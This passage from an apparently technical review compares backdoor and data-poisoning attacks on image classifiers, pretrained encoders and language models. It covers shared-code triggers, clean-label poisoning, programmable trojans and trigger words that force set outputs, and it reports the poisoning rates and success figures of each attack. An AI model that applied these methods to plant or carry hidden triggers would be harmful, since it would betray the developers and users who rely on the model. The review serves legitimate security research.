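But the transfer is weak evidence for the conjecture, because VGG11 was trained on triggered examples and could have learned the patterns from scratch. The yellow square used by Gu and colleagues would pass the same test, even though it isn't an adversarial example.

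Huang and colleagues ran a more direct test by applying Marksman's triggers to a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, with a single target class. The triggers sent 0.63% of the images to the target. Their clean classifier mislabelled 5.68% of ordinary images, which is also 0.63% per wrong class if the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, so the triggers apparently had no effect. Adversarial perturbations they computed on another clean model of the same design succeeded 74.8% of the time. The test covers only one class and one dataset, but the gap is so large that the conjecture looks wrong for Marksman, and nearly all of the attack seems to come from the backdoored model's weights.

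A result from Doan and colleagues seems to support the same conclusion. When they set α to 1, so that the classifier had no backdoor, the success rate fell to 0. This result is harder to interpret, because Han and colleagues' network, described earlier, succeeded almost every time against unmodified classifiers whose weights it could use. A generator still training against the clean classifier should have found some of the same weaknesses, so perhaps setting α to 1 also stopped the generator's training.

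The backdoor may also give its owner little advantage over outsiders. An outsider who has similar data but not the weights could train a substitute model and reach roughly the same 74.8%, compared with 100% for Marksman's owner. The owner's advantage on CIFAR-10 would then be about 25 points, assuming the backdoored classifier is about as vulnerable to such perturbations as the clean one. With substitutes of other designs and a tighter limit on the perturbation, the outsider's rate was between 41% and 61%, so the owner's advantage would be larger.

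Other attacks deliberately combine planted and natural weaknesses. Huang and colleagues use adversarial perturbations from a clean model as triggers. These already push an image towards the target class, so the poisoned examples only have to strengthen that effect. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, the success rate was on average 34 points higher than on a clean classifier. With the share of altered images fixed at 10%, the attack reached 63.5% on TinyImageNet, where patches and Marksman had both failed. The attack is probably less secret, because an outsider could compute similar perturbations from their own clean model.

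### Which attack came first

c-BaN could send an input to any target class two years before Marksman, which Doan and colleagues describe as, to their knowledge, the first attack of its kind to do so. Salem and colleagues state formally that, for every class, some trigger at some location should make the model output that class. This is essentially the second equation of the definition, and even their simplest attack, which uses random blocks in separate regions, is meant to satisfy it.

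The Marksman paper cites theirs, but only as an example of triggers that vary. The only earlier attacks it lists as offering a choice of target are the two that were limited to three and four classes. Huang and colleagues later repeated the claim that Marksman was first.

c-BaN was probably not the first either. The designers of a "programmable" trojan had already proposed in 2019 that the attacker should choose the target after deployment. Salem and colleagues have a better claim to the first generator that takes a class and trains jointly with the backdoored model. Marksman's own contribution was to make the triggers faint, to let them depend on the image, and to show that the method works with 43 and 200 classes.

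### What the attacker has to control

In Marksman, the attacker runs the whole training process, so a dishonest model supplier could use the attack but someone who can only tamper with data could not. Two later attacks also use a trigger generator but require less control over training.

*Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server. Each malicious device first trains its generator against the current shared model, then trains its copy of the model on the resulting triggers and submits the update. A strict limit on pixel changes weakened the attack when it was tight enough to hide the trigger, so *Venomancer* used a penalty on visible differences instead.

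They report high accuracy on both ordinary and triggered images with only 2% of the devices under the attacker's control. That figure makes the attack look easier than it was, because the two malicious devices took part in every round. The server selected ten of the 100 devices each time, so the two supplied a fifth of the updates. With random selection, one of them would have taken part only about every fifth round.

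Yin and colleagues' attack, FFCBA, needs control of the data only. In the version that works without knowledge of the victim's design, the attacker trains the generator against a clean stand-in model in two stages:

1. The generator learns patterns that move images from other classes into the target class, both in the stand-in's answers and in its internal features.
2. The attacker fine-tunes the generator on images that already belong to the target class, since these are the ones to be poisoned.

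The attacker then adds each class's pattern to a few images of that same class and leaves their labels correct. The patterns are strong enough to mask the images' natural features, so the victim's model learns to rely on the patterns instead. Altering 0.4% of the training images (200 images on CIFAR-10, or 20 per class) was enough. The success rate was at least 99% on all three datasets, even when the victim's model had a very different design from the stand-in.

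This generator exploits natural weaknesses to some extent. Unlike Marksman's patterns, its patterns had a real effect on clean models, succeeding 30% and 27% of the time on two classifiers with 100 ImageNet classes. Yin and colleagues take these results as proof that the attack depends on planting a backdoor, and the rise to over 99% after poisoning supports them.

Marksman's attacker must also be able to edit the image file before it reaches the classifier. Doan and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave physical triggers to future work. A pattern that changes every pixel by at most 5% would be hard to reproduce on a real stop sign, where light and camera angle alter the pixels far more. Salem and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print c-BaN's blocks and attach them to an object, which is more plausible because the blocks are compact and visible.

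## Triggers built from a code shared by all classes

Marksman lets an attacker target any class, but the attacker must control the training. An attacker who can only alter some of the training images has a harder problem, because the usual methods seem to need separate altered images for each target class. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, reached most of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K by altering 0.16% of its roughly 1.28 million training images. They estimate that applying the usual methods to all the classes would mean altering more than 10%. Their method gives similar classes similar triggers, so an altered image for one class also helps the model learn the triggers for others.

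### From class averages to bits

The attacker in this scenario can change both the images and their labels, and the victim then trains a model from scratch. The attacker never sees that model but can download a public classifier, called the surrogate, that does a similar job. The attack has five steps:

1. Run 25 images of each class through the surrogate and record its internal features, the list of numbers just before the final layer.
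2. Reduce these lists to n numbers each with linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which classes lie far apart compared with the spread inside each class. Schneider and colleagues used n = 30.
3. Average the results for each class, then average the class averages to get a central point.
4. Give each class n bits. Bit i is 1 if the class's average is above the central point in direction i, and 0 if it is not.
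5. Draw each class's bits as a pattern, add the pattern to a few randomly chosen images, and relabel those images as that class.

The trigger has two versions, which draw the bits differently. The patch version is a grid of 30 black and white squares in the top left corner. Each square measures 8 by 8 pixels, and together they cover 3.8% of the image. The blend version divides the whole image into 30 rectangles and tints each with one of two colours at 20% strength.

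After deployment, the attacker looks up the code for the desired class and draws its bits on an image. The trigger function T(c, x) depends on the class c only through its code, and it hardly depends on the image x.

### A small example

Suppose that there are four classes and that the surrogate's features reduce to two directions. The central point is (0, 4).

| Class | Average | Bits | Pattern |
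|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | 1 0 | White, black |
| Horse | (5, 7) | 1 1 | White, white |
| Car | (−4, 2) | 0 0 | Black, black |
| Truck | (−4, 6) | 0 1 | Black, white |

In this example, the first direction separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates large things from small ones. The directions in a real model rarely have such simple names.

The attacker now adds many altered images for cats, horses and cars, but only one for trucks. The first square is white if the label is an animal and black if it is a vehicle, and the second is white if the label is a large thing and black if it is a small one. The model can fit nearly all of the altered images by learning these two rules, and it already has features for both distinctions because it needs them to classify ordinary images. When it receives an image with a black square followed by a white one, the first square shifts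 the image's features towards those of vehicles and the second towards those of large things. The resulting features resemble those of trucks, even though the model has seen this combination only once.

Arbitrary codes would not have this effect. Suppose the first square were white for cats and trucks and black for horses and cars. The square would then have to represent something that cats and trucks share and horses and cars lack. Such a feature is not useful for the model's normal task, so the model would have to memorise each pattern separately, and training on examples for three classes would help very little with the fourth.

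### Results on ImageNet-1K

Schneider and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on the altered data. For comparison, they also gave each class a grid of randomly coloured squares, the same size and in the same position as the coded grid. The table shows the average attack success rate, in per cent, across all 1,000 target classes.

| Altered images | Share of training set | Per class | Coded patch | Random patch | Coded blend | Random blend |
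|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 2 | 80.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 5 | 95.5 | 2.1 | 74.9 | 0.1 |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 8 | 95.7 | 100 | 92.9 | 0.1 |

With 1,000 classes, a trigger that has no effect scores 0.1%. The backdoors did not reduce clean accuracy, which was between 68.5% and 69.8% for the backdoored models and 68.5% for a clean model.

The random patches go from almost useless with five images per class to perfect with eight because of when the model learns them. Schneider and colleagues found that it learned random patterns only after about 70 passes through the data, when it started to overfit, which means memorising individual training images. They stopped each training run once accuracy stopped improving or overfitting began, as many developers do. With five images per class, training ended before the model had memorised the patterns, but with eight it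 memorised practically all of them in time. The model learns the coded patterns gradually from the start, so a developer who stopped training early enough to keep it from learning them would also get a less accurate model.

The advantage of the code therefore depends partly on how long the victim trains. A less cautious developer who trained for longer might well produce a model that responds to random patches after only five examples per class.

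The estimate of 10% was also much too high, because separate, unrelated random patches worked with eight poisoned images per class, or 0.62% of the training set. The coded patch reduces the poisoning needed by a factor of about two to four, but where both kinds of patch work, the random one works better. The code matters much more for the blend triggers, which the model never learned in their random form.

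These results also weaken the case for trained generators. Separate patches failed on TinyImageNet's 200 classes in the previous section with about 50 altered images per class, but here they worked on 1,000 classes with eight per class. The earlier failures must have had more to do with the design of the patches or the small images than with the number of classes.

### Why 30 bits fail to separate some classes

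The coded patch levels off at 95.7%, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to the length of the code. This explanation may seem odd, since 1,000 classes need only about ten bits and 30 bits allow more than a billion codes. If the attacker assigned 30-bit codes at random, the chance that at least two of the 1,000 classes shared a code would be about 1 in 2,000.

But the codes come from the classes' features, so similar classes often fall on the same side of the central point in every direction and get the same code. Suppose the four-class example gains a fifth class, vans, with an average of (−5, 6). The central point moves to (−1, 4.4), the other classes keep their bits, and vans get 0 1, the same as trucks. The two classes now share a trigger, so the attacker cannot choose between "van" and "truck" for a given picture. A third direction would separate them if vans and trucks fell on opposite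 sides of the central point in that direction, with codes such as 0 1 0 and 0 1 1.

If K classes have only M different codes, the attacker can make only M triggered versions of any image, so the average success rate cannot exceed M/K. For example, with 1,000 classes and 957 different codes, the limit would be 95.7%.

The results for individual classes fit this explanation. With 5,000 altered images, the median success rate was 100%, but at least one class stayed at 0%. With 2,000, the median was 98%, well above the average of about 80%. The attack therefore works almost every time for most classes, but rarely or never for a minority.

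ImageNet has many classes that are hard to tell apart. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists overlapping and ambiguous class definitions among the dataset's faults. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of a picture labeled "projectile" that one could reasonably call a missile. An attacker who wants the model to output one of these classes may not care much if it outputs the other.

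A longer code would separate more classes, but Schneider and colleagues expect it would also require more altered images, because the model would have more squares to learn.

### Classes with a single altered image

The four-class example assumes that what the model learns from one class's trigger carries over to another's. Schneider and colleagues call this inter-class poison transferability. They define it as occurring when raising the success rate on one set of classes, A, also raises the average success rate on another set, B, that shares no classes with A.

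To measure it, they put 100 ImageNet classes in B and the other 900 in A, and gave each class in B exactly one altered image. As they added more altered images to A, the success rate on B rose from almost nothing to over 70%. With random patches, adding images to A did not change the success rate on B.

The attack does not need many helping classes. A second test always used 4,600 altered images, 100 of them in B. The success rate on B was 72.8% when the other 4,500 were spread over 900 classes, with five in each, and 67.7% when they were spread over 100 classes, with 45 in each.

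Schneider and colleagues conclude that protecting one sensitive class requires protecting the whole dataset. For example, a developer might check the images in one class carefully but miss a single altered one. That image barely helps an attacker who uses random patches, but it is enough for one who has altered images in other classes with the shared code. The test did not include a class with no altered images.

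Transfer also suits an attacker who cannot choose which images to control. Someone who buys expired domains from a list of web images, as described earlier, gets a scattering of pictures from many classes, perhaps only one or two from each. The list's publisher has already fixed the captions, but the attacker can put any picture at each address and add to it the trigger for the class named in the caption. Schneider and colleagues point out that their attack requires control of 0.15% of a dataset, and that researchers studying expired domains found ways to control more than that.

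### Up to 6,000 classes

For larger tests, Schneider and colleagues took the 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 largest classes from the full ImageNet collection and altered 12,000 images in each test. The last two columns show success rates in per cent.

| Classes | Training images | Altered per class | Share altered | Coded patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0 million | 6 | 0.40% | 99.73 | 99.98 |
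| 4,000 | 5.5 million | 3 | 0.22% | 91.75 | 0.03 |
| 6,000 | 7.8 million | 2 | 0.15% | 47.31 | 0.02 |

In their abstract, they claim control over models with as many as 6,000 classes after altering just 0.15% of the training data. Those figures come from the last row, where the attack succeeded only 47.31% of the time. That is still about 2,800 times the rate expected by chance, and an attacker with several pictures could try again. But if the failures are concentrated in certain classes, as they were on ImageNet-1K, trying again will not help with those classes. The result for 4,000 classes better supports a claim of control.

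They also expect that an attacker will need to alter a smaller share of the data as datasets grow, but the evidence for this is poor. Altering two images per class, or about 0.15% of the data, gave an attack success rate of 80.1% on 1,000 classes and 47.31% on 6,000. The two experiments used different models and surrogates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that larger datasets require altering a larger share.

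The result for 2,000 classes complicates the explanation about code length. By the M/K limit, a success rate of 99.73% requires at least 1,995 different codes, so 30 bits separated almost all of these classes, even though there are twice as many as in ImageNet-1K. Either these classes are less alike than ImageNet-1K's, or the surrogate was better at telling them apart. The surrogate was CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, because no ready-made classifier existed for these classes.

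The tests with CLIP also show that the universal backdoor can work when the surrogate and the victim have different designs. This answers the objection by Yin and colleagues, in their paper on SFIBA, that the attack "requires precise knowledge of the victim model". The surrogate and the victim had the same design on ImageNet-1K. In the larger tests, the surrogate was a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small pieces, and the victim was a 101-layer residual network, a very different design. The attack still succeeded 91.75% of the time on 4,000 classes, where random patches had no effect.

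### What the later attacks changed

Anyone who looks at one of these altered images will see a black-and-white grid in the corner and probably a wrong label. Later attacks try to make the images less conspicuous. FFCBA leaves the labels correct, and SFIBA hides each class's trigger in a separate small region. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, keep the shared code but turn it into faint noise.

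| Attack | Trigger | Classes in the test | Altered images per class | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal backdoor (patch) | Black-and-white grid | 1,000 | 2 | 80.1 |
| Universal backdoor (patch) | Black-and-white grid | 1,000 | 5 | 95.5 |
| FFCBA | Noise resembling the target class, with correct labels | 100 | About 5 | Over 99 |
| SFIBA | Change to one small block | 100 | About 32 | Over 99 |
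| IU | Faint noise over the whole image | 1,000 | 2 | 72.0 |
| IU | Faint noise over the whole image | 1,000 | 8 | 93.8 |

All of these figures are for ImageNet classes, but FFCBA and SFIBA were tested on an easier task, with a tenth as many classes and victim models that started from pretrained ones. Schneider and colleagues did not test their attack on pretrained models.

### Correct labels

A model is less likely to learn a trigger from correctly labelled images, because it can predict the label "truck" from the truck alone. Yin and colleagues tried to extend two single-target clean-label attacks by generating different noise for each class. The average success rates were 11.1% and 15.3%.

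The version of FFCBA described in the previous section solves this with patterns strong enough to mask an image's natural features. A quicker version suits an attacker who knows the victim's design. It adds fine detail from other pictures to images of one class, which makes the surrogate much less likely to classify them correctly. It then trains the generator to produce noise that makes the surrogate assign them to their own class again. To do this, the noise has to be stronger than both the added detail and the natural features.

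Because the quicker version learns each class's pattern only from images of that class, its patterns transfer less well. On CIFAR-10, when the surrogate was a residual network and the victim a transformer, the quicker version succeeded 74.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the slower version. When the surrogate was a transformer, with 100 ImageNet classes, the quicker version succeeded 62% to 74% of the time on three of the four other designs, while the slower version stayed above 99%.

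FFCBA doesn't use bits, but it relies on the same principle as the shared code. Its trigger for trucks resembles features that the model learns from ordinary trucks, so clean images of trucks also help the model learn the trigger. Yin and colleagues attribute the low number of altered images FFCBA needs to this resemblance.

Keeping the labels correct takes extra preparation, because the attacker has to train a generator as well as obtain a surrogate. It also means they can put the trigger for trucks only on pictures of trucks, whereas with wrong labels they could put it on any picture.

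### Separate regions

Unlike attacks that use a shared code, SFIBA keeps the classes' triggers as far apart as possible, using the image blocks and colour channels described earlier. Yin and colleagues observed that a faint trigger usually stops working if the attacker moves it, so the attacker can use a different position for each class.

They support this with a proof, but its assumptions are far from the real attack. It treats the network as a formula that averages the labels of similar training images, and assumes as many altered images as clean ones. Their experiments, which altered at most 3% of the images, are better evidence.

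Within each block, the attack separates the picture into frequencies and changes only their strength. It leaves the phase, which carries most of the visible structure, unchanged. Triggers alternate between horizontal and vertical from one block to the next. Without the frequency step, and at the same visual quality, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.1%, about what chance would give with ten classes.

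Developers often shift, rotate or crop training images at random, and this could move one class's trigger into another's position. Yin and colleagues therefore leave a gap beside each block as wide as the block itself. An image with sides of L pixels then has room for ⌊L/2l⌋² blocks with sides of l pixels, and the three colour channels triple the number of targets:

- CIFAR-10 (L = 32, l = 8): 12 targets for 10 classes
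- German traffic signs (L = 64, l = 8): 48 targets for 43 classes
- ImageNet (L = 256, l = 12): 300 targets for the 100 classes in the test

SFIBA at these settings could not cover all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Smaller blocks would make room for more targets, and a single trigger on CIFAR-10 worked in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Blocks of that size would give a 256-pixel image room for 3,072 targets, but it is unknown whether a model could learn that many at once.

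Separate triggers also require more data. The model learns nothing about one class's trigger from examples of another's, so each class needs enough examples of its own. Yin and colleagues altered 3% of CIFAR-10, or 150 images per class, and 2.5% of the ImageNet images. The average success rate was above 99% on all three datasets, even with random shifts and rotations during training, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 points.

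SFIBA describes its triggers as invisible, based on several measures of image quality. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images are more alike. SFIBA scored about 40 decibels, equivalent to a typical change of 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. But this is an average over the whole image, and an ImageNet trigger occupies one colour channel of a block that covers 0.22% of the image. The same score would allow a typical change of around 90 levels inside the block, which might show up as a small coloured spot.

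The universal backdoor can work on small images, though perhaps with a noticeable loss of accuracy. Yin and colleagues also argue, with some reason, that it is unsuited to small images and to datasets with few classes. Thirty squares of 8 by 8 pixels take up 1,920 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024. Linear discriminant analysis can also find at most nine directions for ten classes, so the code could not have 30 bits. But when they re-ran the attack on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 94% of the time on one model and 100% on another. In the re-run for the FFCBA paper, the success rates were 99% and 100%, but clean accuracy fell by 3.4 and 5.7 points.

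### Fainter patterns from the same code

Lin and colleagues use the universal backdoor's codes, lengthened to 50 bits, but replace the drawing step with a neural network. They treat each class as a point in a graph and connect two classes if their codes differ in fewer than five bits. If the codes differ in d bits, the connection has strength 0.1^(d/5), which is 1 for identical codes, 0.63 for one differing bit and 0.16 for four.

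A graph convolutional network then produces a noise pattern for each class. In this kind of network, the output for each point depends on its neighbours as well as its own data. Training penalises patterns that are too visible or that fail to make a public ResNet-18 predict the target class. The attacker adds the patterns to training images and changes the labels, as in the universal backdoor.

The connections matter most when the noise must be faint. In one test, Lin and colleagues altered 0.62% of the images and varied only the visibility limit and the connections. At 26 decibels (a typical change of 13 levels), the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time with connections and 83.9% without. At 30 decibels (8 levels), the figures were 91.3% and 15.1%. This is good evidence that sharing between classes helps the attack succeed, since a faint pattern alone gives the model very little to learn from.

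Too many connections between classes can lower the success rate. When Lin and colleagues linked all classes that differed in fewer than ten bits, the rate at 30 decibels dropped from 91.3% to 77.6%. They attribute the drop to interference between the patterns.

The attack's success rate was 72.0% when 0.16% of the images were altered and 91.3% when 0.62% were. The main results list a slightly higher rate, 93.8%, at 0.62%. The abstract's claim of a success rate of up to 91.3% "under poisoning rates as low as 0.16%" combines figures from different experiments.

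Lin and colleagues compare their attack, IU, only with the blend version of the universal backdoor, which scored 0.4% at the lowest poisoning rate. The patch version scored higher than IU, reaching 80.1%, 95.5% and 95.7% with two, five and eight images per class, against 72.0%, 85.8% and 93.8% for IU. Replacing the visible grid with faint noise therefore lowers the score by about two to ten points.

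They also varied the length of the code, and the results bear on the earlier question of why some classes fail. With 0.62% of the images altered, the success rate was 83.8% with 40 bits, 92.7% with 50 and 95.3% with 60. They attribute the improvement to fewer classes sharing a code, but this is probably only part of the reason. The universal backdoor reached 95.7% on the same dataset with 30 bits, a rate that requires at least 957 different codes, and adding ten bits should not make different codes identical. A shorter code also leaves more pairs of classes that differ in fewer than five bits, which adds connections to the graph and may cause the same interference.

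IU does worse on other model designs and smaller datasets. Against a transformer, it succeeded 5.1% of the time with 0.16% of the images altered and 75.4% with 0.62%. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 31 altered images per class to reach 72.0%, which it achieved on ImageNet-1K with two per class. Lin and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce one another. If so, an attack that depends on sharing needs fewer altered images per class as the number of classes grows, at least until the classes' codes become too similar.

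It is less clear how much of IU's success comes from the backdoor. Lin and colleagues train the noise to fool a clean ResNet-18, and the main model they attack has the same architecture, so some of the noise patterns might work on it without any poisoning. The weak result against the transformer at the lowest poisoning rate is consistent with that, although a transformer may also be slower to learn this kind of noise.

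## Targets unknown to the attacker when the backdoor is planted

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker knows the classifier's classes when planting the backdoor. But people who download a model often keep only its encoder and train new final layers for their own classes. An attacker who publishes the model cannot know those classes in advance, so the trigger has to describe the target.

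Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019) designed a backdoor of this kind in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, using a picture to describe the target. They call it programmable because the attacker can produce triggers for new targets on demand.

### A patch that stands for a picture

The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker takes a public ImageNet classifier, alters the weights of its encoder while training a trigger generator alongside it, and publishes the altered model.
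2. The victim downloads the model, keeps the encoder and trains new final layers for a different task.
3. The attacker finds a picture of whatever the victim's model should report. The generator turns this picture into a small patch, and the attacker pastes the patch somewhere on another image.

For example, if the victim's model recognises animals, a patch made from a picture of a guinea pig can make the model label a bird as a guinea pig.

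Let F be the clean encoder, F′ the altered one, and C the victim's final layers. Let x be an ordinary image, r the attacker's reference picture, and P(r) the patch that the generator makes from it. Writing x ⊕ P(r) for the image with the patch pasted on, Ji and colleagues set two conditions:

- C(F′(x)) = C(F(x))
- C(F′(x ⊕ P(r))) = C(F(r))

The first means the victim gets the same answers on ordinary images as with a clean encoder. The second means a patched image gets the answer the reference picture would get with a clean encoder.

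Neither condition contains a class label. Suppose the attacker pastes a patch made from a picture of a tulip onto a photograph of a rose, and the altered encoder produces the features of a tulip. The final layers receive only those features, so they will output "tulip" if the victim trained them with a tulip class, or "plant" if the victim's classes are broader. The attacker doesn't need to know the number or names of the victim's classes. They only need a picture that the model would put in the class they want, so the target c in the trigger function T(c, x) is now a picture.

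The attacker cannot train against every set of final layers that a victim might build, so Ji and colleagues used the original ImageNet layers and held them fixed. They trained the model to classify ordinary images correctly and to assign patched images the class of the reference picture. Planting the backdoor therefore required ImageNet's labels, but not the victim's.

This training goal is weaker than the second condition. Two flowers can get the same ImageNet label even though their features differ in ways that matter for classifying flowers. A patch that works with the original final layers may therefore fail with new ones.

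### Results from 2019

Ji and colleagues first tested the altered models with their original 1,000 classes, using randomly chosen reference pictures. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the attack success rate divided by the backdoored model's clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate | Success relative to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
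| VGG16 | 73.37 | 72.38 | 50.27 | 69 |
| ResNet50 | 76.15 | 73.88 | 37.55 | 51 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.81 | 69.32 | 31.04 | 45 |

These rates are far above the 0.1% expected by chance, but far below Marksman's 99.9% with 200 known classes.

Ji and colleagues attribute VGG16's lead to its size, since a larger model has more spare capacity for a hidden task. This explanation is doubtful because most of VGG16's weights are in its final layers, which the attack doesn't change. Its encoder has about 15 million weights, fewer than ResNet50's roughly 23 million.

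The model's accuracy on reference pictures limits the attack's success rate. A perfect trigger makes the model respond as it would to the reference picture, so if the model mistakes a picture of a tulip for a rose, a trigger made from that picture produces "rose" instead of the intended "tulip". VGG16 correctly classifies 72.38% of ordinary images, so perfect triggers made from randomly chosen reference pictures would succeed about 72% of the time.

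An attacker can get around much of this limit by choosing a picture that the model recognises easily. Also, 72% is not a strict upper limit for the system Ji and colleagues trained, because its generator processes the reference picture with a separate ResNet50 and is trained to target the picture's true class even when VGG16 would get it wrong.

### A new classifier for flowers

In the more important test, Ji and colleagues tried the backdoored VGG16 on classes that the attacker had not used. Following an official TensorFlow tutorial for retraining a classifier, they kept the model's encoder and trained new final layers to recognise five kinds of flower. The new classifier's accuracy on clean images was 91.56%, compared with 91.70% with a clean encoder.

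The attack success rate was 38.15%, excluding pairs in which the reference picture and the attacked image showed the same kind of flower. On a classifier with a clean encoder, the same patches produced the target class 3.14% of the time, and 87.24% of the images were still classified correctly. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the altered encoder.

The 38% success rate also suggests that the attacker had some control over the answer. If the patches had only scrambled the features, and the model had then chosen at random among the four wrong classes, the rate would have been at most 25%. But 38% is low for an attacker who gets only one attempt, and retraining the encoder as well lowers it further.

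The flower classifier recognised more than 90% of the reference pictures, so poor recognition of those pictures cannot explain most of these failures. The weaker training goal is a more likely cause. ImageNet-1K has very few classes of flower, so training did little to make the generator preserve the differences between a tulip and a rose.

An outsider may be able to do something similar without planting anything. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes attackers who download a public encoder and compute almost invisible changes to images, meant to steer any classifier built on that encoder towards a chosen target. They do this without access to the classifier's task. The 3.14% baseline does not rule this out, because it measures only how well the backdoor's patches work on a clean encoder. Measuring the backdoor's exclusive advantage would require giving an outsider the altered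 encoder and a patch of the same small size.

### Encoders whose targets are inherited

Whether the attacker can choose the target after planting the backdoor depends on where the description of the target is stored. In the programmable trojan, the description is in the patch, so the attacker can change the target by changing the picture in the patch. Most other backdoors in encoders store the description in the weights, and the trigger only activates it. If a victim builds a classifier on such an encoder, the backdoor's target is the one the attacker chose when planting it.

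Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, proposed a "latent" backdoor aimed at a class that the published model does not have. Their example is a face-recognition model with no class for Elon Musk. The attacker collects pictures of Musk, ties a trigger to the features they produce, and removes him from the model's list of classes. If Tesla later trains its own classifier on the model's encoder and includes Musk as a class, the trigger starts to work.

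Yao and colleagues suggest that attackers could plant such backdoors in case someone becomes worth impersonating years later. But the attacker has to choose that person when planting the backdoor, even though the model doesn't have a class for them yet. If Tesla later adds an employee the attacker hadn't thought of, the trigger still targets Musk.

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) takes a similar approach with encoders trained on unlabelled images. The attacker chooses a task, a target class and a trigger, finds a picture of the target class on the internet, and alters the encoder so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same features as that picture. With a picture of a truck, the attack succeeded 99.73% of the time on a ten-class classifier that the victim had trained on clean data.

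*BadEncoder* also depends on the victim's classifier recognising the attacker's picture. Two other pictures of trucks gave success rates of 11.64% and 0.23%, because the classifier did not recognise them as trucks. This limit is harsher than for the programmable trojan, where an attacker who sees a trigger fail can try another picture, because *BadEncoder*'s picture is already in the weights. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend using several pictures from the start, and using all three together restored the rate to 99.24%.

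They also planted three triggers in one encoder, one each for aeroplanes, horses and trucks, and each succeeded at least 99.7% of the time. An attacker can choose among these three targets for each image, but would have to alter the encoder again to add a fourth.

The same design still dominates recent work on vision encoders. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests a detector on several such attacks, including *BadEncoder*, and lists one reference label for each, such as "banana". *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) extends the approach to models that describe images in words. The attacker needs to know nothing about the model that will use the encoder, but the trigger always imitates one target image.

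*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, November 2026) addresses victims who retrain the whole network, which had defeated the latent backdoor. The attacker fixes both the trigger and the target class in advance, then suppresses the backdoor before publishing the encoder. The victim's own training reactivates it. In one test, the target was "parking lot", one of 45 classes in the RESISC satellite image set. The trigger almost never worked in the published encoder, but it succeeded 87.05% of the time after the victim retrained every layer on clean images.

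This attacker only passes on a target, and must also predict what the victim will do with the encoder. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker can collect a small set of images for the same kind of task. When they planted the backdoor with photographs of house numbers and the victim retrained on similar photographs, the trigger changed the answer to the target digit in 45.22% of eligible cases. When the victim retrained on MNIST's handwritten digits, which have the same ten classes, the figure was 0.04%, so knowing the names of the victim's classes was not enough.

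### A choice that the attacker discovers later

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, planted a backdoor in a text encoder by tying each trigger word to an arbitrary list of feature values that did not represent any class. When a victim later trains a classifier on the encoder, the classifier assigns each list to one of its classes. The attacker can learn which class each trigger produces by submitting sentences that contain it, and can then choose among those classes.

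With eight triggers, the attacker could reach on average 95% and 90% of the classes in two four-class tasks and 67.8% in a nine-class task. Sixteen triggers raised the last figure to 82%. The attacker doesn't know any of the targets when planting the backdoor and can choose among several later, but the victim's training determines which ones are available. If none of the triggers ends up producing "not spam", for example, the attacker cannot correct this.

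Shen and colleagues spaced the lists of values evenly, hoping to hit as many classes as possible. This seems to have helped only a little. If each of eight triggers landed in one of K classes at random, the expected share of classes hit would be 1 − (1 − 1/K)⁸, or 90% for four classes and 61% for nine. For sixteen triggers and nine classes, it would be 85%, slightly more than they measured. An attacker who wants to reach one particular class out of many would need a large number of triggers.

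### What counts as a target in a language model

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can give about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. By the earlier calculation, a trigger would need about 1,560 bits to specify any one of them, compared with ten bits for a classifier with 1,000 classes. Most of these answers are gibberish, and an attacker usually cares more about the meaning of an answer than its exact words. The target may therefore be a fixed text, a way of changing the answer, or a kind of behaviour.

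A trigger tied to one response is the closest match to a fixed-target backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses eight of these to test a defence on models that write by filling in blanks. Each trigger, such as the word "kerfuffle", makes the model produce one set text, with a success rate of at least 87%. All eight are in the same model, so an attacker could choose only among those eight responses, much as with the three pictures in *BadEncoder*.

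A trigger can also be tied to a rule that determines the response. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) calls this a dynamic target. In its example, a model describes computer code, and the trigger makes it write "This method is thread safe" before its usual description. The number of possible responses is unlimited, but the attacker fixed the rule at planting and cannot use the trigger to make a different claim about the code. This corresponds to an all-to-all backdoor in a classifier.

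*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) describes two attacks on models that answer in words about images. One inserts a fixed phrase when a certain concept appears in the image. The other makes the model write "dog" where it should write "cat", even though the training data used to plant the backdoor contained no examples of the affected label. The attacker still chooses the substitution in advance, so a target's absence from the training data doesn't prove that the attacker can choose a new one later.

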